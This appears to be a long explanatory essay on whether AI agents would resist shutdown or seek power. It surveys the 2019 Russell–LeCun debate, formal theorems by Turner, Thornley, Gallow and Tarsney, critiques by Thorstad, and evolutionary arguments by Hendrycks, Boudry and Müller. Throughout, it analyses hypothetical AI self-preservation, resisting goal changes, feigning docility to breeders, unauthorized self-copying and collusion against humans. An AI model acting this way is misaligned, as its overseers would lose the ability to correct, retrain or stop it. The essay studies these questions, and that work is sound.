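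Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan. People might retaliate, he said, and an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. Zador has a good point that violence is risky and often unnecessary. But as Russell pointed out, the forcefield would also leave people unable to stop the machine, so Zador's objection gives reason to doubt that the robot would kill people but not that it would protect itself.

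LeCun also replied that designers can correct a bad objective when problems appear. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws and education only influence people from outside. Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell thought this supported his own side, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He added, "Fortunately they were able to reset it".

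The episode supports both men, because a large company deployed a bad objective and then changed it. But Facebook's software had no way to foresee the change or oppose it. An agent that can foresee a new goal is in the same position as the chess robot facing a switch to checkers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineer will tell the coffee robot to fetch tea instead. The robot's expected score is again 0.99 if it leaves the engineer alone, and 1 if it prevents the change. People's ability to edit the objective is therefore a safeguard only if the agent has no good way to stop the edit, or no reason to. LeCun came close to this point when he suggested that the real disagreement might be over the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with objectives that people could not modify.

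LeCun also argued that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", citing the fact that non-social animals such as orangutans don't seek to dominate. This is weak evidence, because an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from ruling others, so someone who believes in instrumental goals wouldn't expect it to try. In the coffee model, an instrumental goal is exactly as strong as the benefit it brings. For the robot that benefit is only 0.01, but it still decides the outcome because nothing weighs against it. LeCun is right in a more limited sense, because designers can outweigh an instrumental goal or remove the reason for it, whereas an animal's fear of death doesn't go away when its work is done.

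### Logic and forecasts in the 2019 debate

Some of the scepticism in 2019 was about timing. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared worrying about such machines to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century. They wrote that robots still struggled to turn doorknobs. Agents can now complete a day's software work, so timing is a much weaker reason to set the subject aside, although completing long tasks doesn't show that a system weighs every action by its expected reward.

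Bengio thought the remaining dispute was whether people could handle the gap between the objective they give a machine and what they actually value. He wasn't sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to hope so. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. Zador agreed with much of this summary and agreed that the problem was unsolved.

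Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right about the robot he described. If an agent maximizes expected reward, might be shut down before it finishes, and can prevent shutdown without losing any reward, then preventing it is the best choice. LeCun did not find an error in that reasoning, but he doubted that competent people would build such an agent. His doubt, Russell's claim that designers will leave gaps in their safeguards, and Mallah's claim about commercial pressure are all forecasts that mathematics can't settle.

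The history of corporations and governments offers some evidence about how institutions handle bad objectives. LeCun pointed out that societies have long used laws to steer these bodies, which are also more powerful than any individual. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet they foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun admitted that such control occasionally fails. Bengio worried that a more powerful agent could exploit a badly chosen objective more easily than individual humans, whose damage was limited and local, and that people would have less time to react. His worry deserves more weight than it got in the debate, since LeCun's case depends on people having time to notice a mistake and fix it.

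### How strongly a system optimizes

In her remark about the person sent for coffee, Mitchell disputes the view of intelligence behind the argument. She told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave in the way supporters call rational, gathering resources without limit and guarding against every interruption. She also said nobody worries that Sora, an OpenAI system that generated videos, might resist being turned off before it finished one. She thinks people suspect language models of such motives because the models communicate in words.

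The usual reply is that the argument concerns systems that optimize much harder than people do. A person fetching coffee has other goals, and disabling the boss's phone to avoid a change of orders would take effort and might get the person fired, so c in the model is large. Most people also don't care about raising their chance of success from 99% to 100%. Sora is a poor comparison because, like Boudry's chess program, it has no means of protecting itself.

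A robot built to settle for good enough would have no need to prevent its own shutdown when shutdown is unlikely, but it would when the risk is high enough. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. If the risk of shutdown is 1%, leaving the off switch alone is acceptable, but so is disabling it, and the robot could choose either. If the risk rises to 10%, leaving the switch alone succeeds only 90% of the time, so disabling it is the only acceptable plan of the two.

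Mitchell's observation does show that intelligence can exist without ruthless optimization, since people are intelligent but seldom pursue goals ruthlessly. Current AI may be closer to people in this respect than to the coffee robot. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that when someone gives a language model a goal in a prompt, its output also depends on its training and earlier instructions. He also points out that Russell, in a later book, predicts self-preservation from "more or less any definite objective". The phrase "more or less" allows exceptions, and Conitzer discusses one of them, an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down.

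Arepo (2026) argues more broadly, in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, that people have defined the thesis so vaguely that it may predict nothing definite about real systems. This criticism is fair for statements such as Hinton's, which don't specify how intelligent an agent must be or how hard it will try to survive. The coffee model is more definite. If an agent protects itself for the reason Russell gives, it should resist more when shutdown is likely and the unfinished job is valuable, and less when resisting has serious drawbacks. It should stop resisting when it has nothing left to do. If an agent resisted just as hard with no task at all, its resistance would need another explanation.

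## What the theorems on power-seeking and shutdown prove

Russell's coffee robot has one reward, which he chose. The instrumental convergence thesis is about almost all goals, so a single example can't establish it. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that earn the most reward.

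### Three ways to stay on and one way to be off

Imagine an agent that must either shut down permanently or stay on and go to one of three rooms, where it will remain. The agent cares only about which of these four end states it reaches, so its goal amounts to a reward for each one. Nobody knows the goal, so suppose each reward is drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that always follows the best plan shuts down in one quarter of cases and stays on in three quarters. With 99 rooms, it would stay on in 99% of cases.

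Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the rewards to be random. Four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is the best choice in the other 18. The same proportion holds for any four different rewards. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

The paper defines power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down averages 0.5, while one that can pick the best of three rooms averages 0.75. By this definition, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power even if it never influences anyone else.

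A larger example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who runs into a ghost goes to a "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are very different from the game's real scoring.

### What the result assumes

The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, and it depends heavily on that patience. Suppose the three rooms open off a corridor, and the agent cares only about its next step. It then compares the corridor with shutdown. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent stays on only half the time.

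Whether an optimal agent seeks power also depends on the layout of its environment. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them. The long road gives a traveller more options, but someone equally likely to be heading for any of the three towns should take the short road two times in three. Turner and colleagues use an abstract example with the same odds to show that an optimal agent doesn't always seek power.

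The theorems also require the agent to be optimal, and the paper warns that trained systems rarely are. These systems usually see only part of their surroundings, and their designers try to choose good rewards instead of arbitrary ones. The paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their toy examples chooses A if its setting is 1 and B if its setting is 2 through 6. Five of its six settings lead to B, even though it isn't trying to achieve anything. A rule that picks A at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

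This makes the argument relevant to imperfect planners. But the argument still relies on counting settings, and a developer who trains a model doesn't choose its settings at random. If only one setting in six leads to A but training reliably finds that setting, the result will be A even though most settings don't lead there.

### Thornley's shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of counting possible goals. The agent only has to act as if it had beliefs and preferences, even if it doesn't want things as people do.

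The agent has a shutdown button and three choices. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose it expects a 30% chance of shutdown if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will interfere, and that one that prefers the outcome of shutting down will try to cause a press. The proof needs six conditions:

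| Condition | What it requires | Whether giving it up would help |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what would follow each choice and judges the choice accordingly | The agent would not think even one step ahead |
| Better chances | It prefers a higher probability of whatever it likes more | It could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what else happens | A natural candidate, but hard to train reliably |
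| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever else is on offer | Some promise, but existing proposals have other faults |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | No clear way for this to keep the agent safe to shut down |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | No clear way for this to keep the agent safe to shut down |

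The result depends mainly on three conditions. Suppose an agent prefers to stay on, and has a 90% chance of doing so if it interferes with the shutdown button and a 70% chance if it leaves the button alone. Backward Induction means the agent treats these choices as gambles. Better Chances makes the 90% gamble more attractive. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation means the agent has no objection to interfering with the button to gain the extra 20 percentage points.

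The penalty for disabling the coffee robot's switch works by removing this indifference. Thornley doubts that developers could be sure of training in a broad and strong enough aversion to button manipulation, because the concept is complicated and they can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of trained systems well.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would escape the theorem, but a useful agent can't easily be that neutral. For example, an agent that prefers finding more facts might find 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life with a long life. Thornley's second theorem implies that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. If it considers a short life with three facts as good as a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five to that short life. The theorem assumes completeness, meaning that the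 agent can rank any two prospects, which Thornley drops in his own design proposal.

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time or other resources, and a third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up to do it. Suppose the fact-finder prefers finding 5 facts today and 7 tomorrow to finding 6 today and 4 tomorrow. Suppose it also prefers 6 today and 4 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers 5 today and 7 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown. It will therefore give up one fact today if that keeps it running to find 7 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. This is a problem for developers, because an agent needs patience to do long jobs well.

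But Thornley has not proved that an agent will prefer to stay on. His theorems apply equally to preventing shutdown and causing it, and an agent that expected to do badly by its own standards would spend resources to get itself switched off. To predict that AI systems will resist shutdown, someone must also show that they will prefer the results of staying on.

### What follows from not knowing the goal

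In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests whether we can predict an agent's choices without knowing its goals. He gives an agent random desires and works out which choices they tend to favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires, or give it more options later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, such as gathering resources.

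A small example shows the bias against chance. Suppose each outcome gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. The toss's expected reward is the average of the rewards for C and D, which is less likely to be the highest of the three. The toss is the best option 29% of the time, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

These biases can conflict. Disabling an operator's controls might keep options open but leave more to chance. In an online exchange about his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

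Gallow also proves that, with random desires, any two specific actions are equally likely to be the better one. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result. Shutting down and going to the first room are equally likely to be the better plan, but staying on is still better three times in four because it makes three such plans possible. The bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later reflects the same effect. He concludes that his results support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe only weakly at best. The bias does support the much smaller claim about avoiding shutdown, since an agent that is off has no choices left.

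Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* comes closest to a general proof that survival is useful. Tarsney points out that a running agent can choose to do nothing, which is all it could do after shutdown. So if surviving has no drawbacks, a running agent has every option it would have had after shutdown, and usually more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose such a position. The result covers any ranking of final outcomes, so it doesn't depend on rewards that arrive step by step. If the extra options improve the agent's prospects whatever it wants, it will even accept some risk to get them.

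Most real choices involve trade-offs, so we can't always say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an equal chance of each of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The first position is better for an agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes, because a good result is certain there and has a 5/6 chance in the second. The second is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, because the chance of getting it is 1/2 there and 1/3 in the first. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

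This problem is worse for predictions about gathering resources than for predictions about survival, because shutdown leaves the agent nothing to trade off. It returns if avoiding shutdown has a downside, such as a risk that the operator catches the agent cheating and retrains it. Tarsney thinks the theory would be most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. The theory may predict very little in a world of many powerful rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and often fails. He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything close to random goals.

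### When the agent's goal changes

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question another item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent would keep its final goals unchanged. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has that goal once it abandons it.

The best reply to the timing argument is that the agent still has its old goal before the change. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot learns that an engineer will switch it to checkers. If it wants as much chess as possible over the whole future, it has a reason to stop the engineer. An agent that only wants to do well at whatever goal it has at the time has no such reason, so the timing argument works better for that agent. Gallow's bias towards keeping present desires also counts against the timing argument.

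Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument is about an AI keeping its goals, not about its survival. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that such critiques don't remove the safety concern but change what evidence is needed to support it.

### Thorstad on agents with many goals

David Thorstad makes a broader criticism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power is useful to an agent from the claims that the agent will pursue it and that it will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this to survival. Avoiding shutdown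 may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as human welfare, so we can't infer anything about what the agent will do until someone specifies its goals and their weights.

That is a gap in the informal argument, but concern for people doesn't always make an agent accept shutdown. A medical AI that values human welfare above everything else, and expects to save many lives, has a strong reason to stay on. Thornley's first theorem doesn't depend on why an agent prefers to keep running, so it applies to this AI if the AI meets its conditions. Such an AI would accept shutdown only if it thought people would be better off with it shut down, or if it cared about doing what they asked.

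Thorstad expects a request to shut down to have both effects, and gives his dog as an example. The dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. An urgent request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it obeys or defies a request, so it won't be indifferent to manipulating the button.

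How much a shutdown request sways an agent depends on how much it trusts the person asking. Suppose that carrying on would save 100 lives if the request to the medical AI is a mistake, and cause 500 deaths if the request is justified. If the AI thinks the chance of a mistake is 80%, carrying on causes a net 20 deaths on average, so it should stop. At 90%, carrying on saves a net 40 lives on average, so it would rather resist. A system that knows much more than its operators, or merely thinks it does, could easily reach 90%. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models people and AI assistants that each lack some information, and concludes that designing good shutdown incentives takes great care even under idealized assumptions. An agent that cared about obedience for its own sake would stop in either case, but developers would have to train it to care and be sure they had succeeded.

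### Ten ways to be off

Thorstad also argues that the same counting argument can favor shutdown. He replaces the single off state with ten states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never return to the rooms. If all 13 end states get random rewards, the agent should now choose Dreamland ten times in 13. So either developers can solve the problem by giving AI enough ways to be off, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

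Counting states proves little by itself. An agent that wants to deliver coffee would value all ten dream states equally, because no coffee arrives in any of them. They would then count as one state, and the odds would return to three in four. The rooms, by contrast, might differ in how much coffee the agent can deliver there. The prediction that agents avoid shutdown still holds, but it now depends on a claim about goals. Most goals that people give AI concern the outside world, and an agent can usually do more about the world while it is running.

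Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had a shuffled version of its values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. He makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might still steal an albino snake. Thorstad argues that, in practice, an agent that has learned what theft is will leave the albino snake alone.

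Current models do generalize in this way, so it is a mistake to treat all goals that fit the training as equally likely. But training may still include too few examples of shutdown. A model can learn plenty about theft from human writing, but it may have had little practice at letting an operator stop it halfway through valuable work. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

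His remaining objection is that the proofs don't cover catastrophic cases, in which an agent's actions would cause human extinction or something comparably bad and people plainly ask it to stop. He is right, since none of the theorems includes a catastrophe. An agent might resist shutdown during a routine job and still accept it in an emergency. The best reply is that people may not recognize the emergency in time, and that an agent that resists in routine cases makes it harder to correct faults while they are small. These are good reasons to want agents that accept shutdown, but they don't make extinction likely. Expecting extinction requires a further argument, which Turner and colleagues and Thornley don't provide.

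### Survival and dominance

The theorems prove only conditional claims about survival. An agent that meets Thornley's conditions and prefers the results of staying on will protect itself, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival if it gives up nothing by doing so. Nobody has proved that training produces agents of either kind.

None of these theorems shows that AI would seek dominance over others. Thornley's model represents people only as a probability that someone presses the shutdown button, so the agent has nobody to threaten. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone.

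Tarsney shows with an example that power need not come at anyone's expense. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them like mushrooms and green peppers. If any one of them asked for different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza without dominating the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could gain control only if the others lost it.

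Even then, an agent might trade or compromise. A theorem about dominance would need several agents with conflicting goals, and conditions under which force or threats work better than a deal. The Hawk-Dove game is a simple model with both features.

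## The view that competition among AI systems will breed selfish ones

Zador and LeCun argued that AI lacks human drives because it never went through natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety agrees that selection produces selfish behaviour but argues that AI is subject to selection too. He expects companies and armies to adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks the systems that spread this way will tend to deceive people, seek power and be hard to switch off.

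He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, even though lions know nothing about genes. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require a drive, so an AI that takes over a person's job can count as selfish without knowing what a person is.

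### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these mentions DNA or living things. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer stopped working properly on many websites and lost its users to Chrome. Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

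AI development easily meets the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt models to different jobs, which creates variation. Developers base new models on old ones, and even when training from scratch they reuse network designs, data and methods that worked before. Customers keep some systems and abandon others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

But by Hendrycks's own account, car designs, legal systems and musical genres also meet Lewontin's conditions, and nobody expects them to seize power. He answers that AI agents, unlike cars, can act on the world. That explains why a bad trait would be more dangerous in an agent, but not why it would spread. The conditions imply only that traits that get a system copied will become more common.

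Hendrycks therefore has to show that selfish traits make AI systems more likely to be copied. Useful systems get copied, but so do systems that only appear useful, if customers can't tell the difference. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may earn its owner more. He also argues that a company is much more likely to turn off an AI that is simple to deactivate than one it has built into its daily operations, so the second kind is more likely to last.

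### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose a company uses two equally common versions of an agent. When managers consider a replacement, one version cooperates and hands over its work, while the other warns that switching would be risky, so managers keep the resisting version 10% more often in each round. The ratio of resisters to compliant agents therefore grows by 10% per round. After 10 rounds it is about 2.6 to 1, and resisters make up 72% of the agents. After 50 rounds they make up 99%.

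Suppose developers also catch and remove a fifth of the resisters in each round. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each round, so the resisters' share falls to 22% after 10 rounds. If developers catch fewer than one in 11 resisters per round, resistance still spreads, but more slowly.

| Resisters that developers remove each round | Resisters' share after 10 rounds | Resisters' share after 50 rounds |
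|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| 5% | 61% | 90% |
| 20% | 22% | 0.2% |

No agent in this example has to want to survive, or even understand what a replacement is. The result depends on how much resistance helps an agent stay in use and how often developers notice the resistance. Nobody has measured either for real AI systems, so the 10% is only an illustration.

The length of a round matters too. If a round is a new commercial model and two come out each year, 50 rounds take 25 years, which gives people time to notice a trend. But Hendrycks points out that systems able to modify their own code might go through hundreds of versions in an hour.

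### Why selection might not favour kindness to humans

Natural selection does produce altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms usually used to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people from AIs far more capable than themselves.

- **Reciprocity.** Animals help others that can repay them, or that will spread their good reputation. People could repay AIs for a while, but Hendrycks expects them to have little to offer eventually. Humans seldom cooperate with ravens for the same reason.
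- **Kin selection.** A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same gene. In the standard formula, it spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a human, relatedness is about zero, and no benefit would be large enough.
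- **Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete groups whose members don't. But a group made up only of AIs might do better than a mixed one, and cooperation within a group often goes with hostility to outsiders.

These mechanisms could make AIs kind to each other but not to people. But the argument assumes that AIs no longer need humans. While people decide which systems to copy, pleasing people is the surest way for a system to spread, so reciprocity strongly favors systems that treat people well. Hendrycks expects competition to push people into giving up that control, but if they keep it, AIs' lack of kinship with humans matters much less.

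Even selfish AIs might not fear for their own existence. Hendrycks notes that a worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, yet its death helps spread the genes it shares with the hive. An AI model could likewise accept retirement and still spread its information, if the developer reuses its design in the next model. He also thinks an AI with a senseless obsession, such as making paperclips, would do badly among rivals without one. His argument therefore predicts traits that help a lineage spread, and these need not include self-preservation or a wish for unlimited power.

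### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or didn't let those dogs reproduce, and this ruthless competition helped make many kinds of dog meek and obedient rather than selfish.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI evolves. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of natural selection in the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates.

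They support the distinction with an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. Instead of dividing populations into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't, he places them in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Some populations are paradigm cases and others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich think AI differs from the paradigm cases in several ways:

| Dimension | Typical animals in the wild | AI development |
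|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| What decides which variants spread | Success in surviving and reproducing | The choices of people with some foresight |

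They consider the last difference the most important, and the others are less reassuring. Inheritance from many sources, for instance, can make a harmful trait spread faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. In an appendix, he argues that people under competitive pressure have little choice, because they select whatever keeps them in business. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument here, because anyone who wants to predict the traits of future AIs needs to know what people are selecting for. But Hendrycks is right that people may not be free to choose those traits, even when they do the selecting.

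Domestication does not guarantee safety either. Boudry and Friederich mention dogs bred to fight, and say that an AI would count as domesticated even if an army had selected it to kill efficiently.

A clever AI might also work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it has to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian version of the objection would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

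The charge of circularity is weak, because a first trace of self-preservation could come from another source, such as imitation of human writing or reasoning about how to finish a task. Selection could then favour the versions that developers were least likely to catch. In the example above, resisters that developers catch 20% of the time almost disappear, while a version that they catch only 5% of the time reaches 90%. But Boudry and Friederich are right that this shows only what could happen, and nobody has shown self-preservation building up over generations of commercial models.

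Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems competed without control for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations, the result would likely be animal-like agents that might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They quote an imaginary example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners copy themselves, and the robots become steadily smarter and deadlier.

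### Evolvable AI and the exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the standard for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The two scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral, respectively.

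The case for the ecosystem scenario draws on decades of experiments with digital evolution. In one system, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites that exploit other programs, and further parasites that exploit the first ones. The programs are extremely simple, so cheating evidently requires neither intelligence nor intent. John (2026) describes newer simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*. One had 10,000 agents on a grid of about a million cells. Agents there developed intelligent behaviour without explicit goals or rewards.

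Müller and colleagues also argue that an evolving system could do harm long before it became superintelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their article, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects even though it has no brain. This example supports the claim that uncontrolled selection breeds exploitation, which Boudry already accepts, but it doesn't show that AI companies are close to allowing such selection.

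The closest current methods have agents improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. His objection seems to apply also to the self-editing agents in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge. These agents try out variants of their own code and keep those that perform better. The paper presents a method to let them keep improving after they would normally reach the limits of their tests.

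Müller and colleagues reject the comparison with farm animals for another reason. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which had little effect on their ability to control a cow, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, while a more capable general agent may also get better at recognizing tests and persuading the people who run them. That could make any motive to escape harder to detect and remove.

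In July, PNAS published Boudry's short commentary *Domesticated, not feral* with a response, *Reply to Boudry*. In the response, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while humans stay in control, because breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour (its "phenotype"). They worry particularly about rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks, it will fail about 100 times.

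Boudry replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is a fair point, but the method wasn't always safe. He and Friederich had mentioned crops, such as some potatoes, that breeding had accidentally made poisonous. Breeders could usually remove a bad plant before it did much damage, whereas a developer may send the same faulty model to millions of people at once. Unlike a plant, a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

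Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security weaknesses without authorization. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. For that scenario to happen, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on, and keep finding computers to run on while people tried to delete them.

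### How dangerous feral AI would be

Boudry thinks that self-copying AIs will probably get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. Attempts to delete them could favour copies that are harder to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues made this argument earlier about any imperfect control over an evolving system.

One reader of Boudry pointed out that AIs wouldn't start from scratch, just as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Earlier breeding would probably affect AIs too, but the effect could fade. In the earlier example, 10 rounds of removing a fifth of the resisters cut their share to 22%. If the removals then stopped and resistance kept its 10% advantage, resisters would regain the majority after 14 more rounds.

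Boudry expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. He argues that computer viruses have spread for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, but feral AI would face the same limit only while it needed people to run power stations and repair computers. The HUN-REN Centre warns of competition rather than parasitism, because an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need to live.

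Boudry admits that humans are an exception to his rule, since our ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction. He replies that people could use tame AIs to hunt down feral ones. Hendrycks similarly proposes a coalition of AIs that restrains any member trying to seize power, but warns that its members might collude against humans. Both proposals work only if the tame systems are stronger than the feral ones and stay tame.

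Dominance is more plausible in the ecosystem scenario than under breeding. In the Hawk-Dove game, fighting spreads when the prize is worth more than the harm from losing. A program with many backup copies loses little if a rival deletes one, so it could fight often without much harm. But it could also move to another computer, which would make any particular machine less worth fighting over.

### Whether a market is a breeder or an ecosystem

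*Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether humans help with selection, reproduction, both or neither. The market for AI can be classified the same way. Humans largely control reproduction, because companies still train and release most models. Selection is harder to classify, because millions of people choose products but none of them chooses the overall result.

Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, think the selection of AI systems looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can copy and modify them. Even if the original developer selects for docility, others may prefer systems that hold users' attention, evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of separate breeders with different tastes. He thinks this variety makes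 it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

He is right, but a dangerous minority may be enough to cause harm. Suppose half of all developers remove a fifth of the resisters in each round, while the other half remove none, and the two halves don't exchange models. After 50 rounds, resisters will have almost disappeared from the first half and taken over the second. If the careless half also sells more, it will grow.

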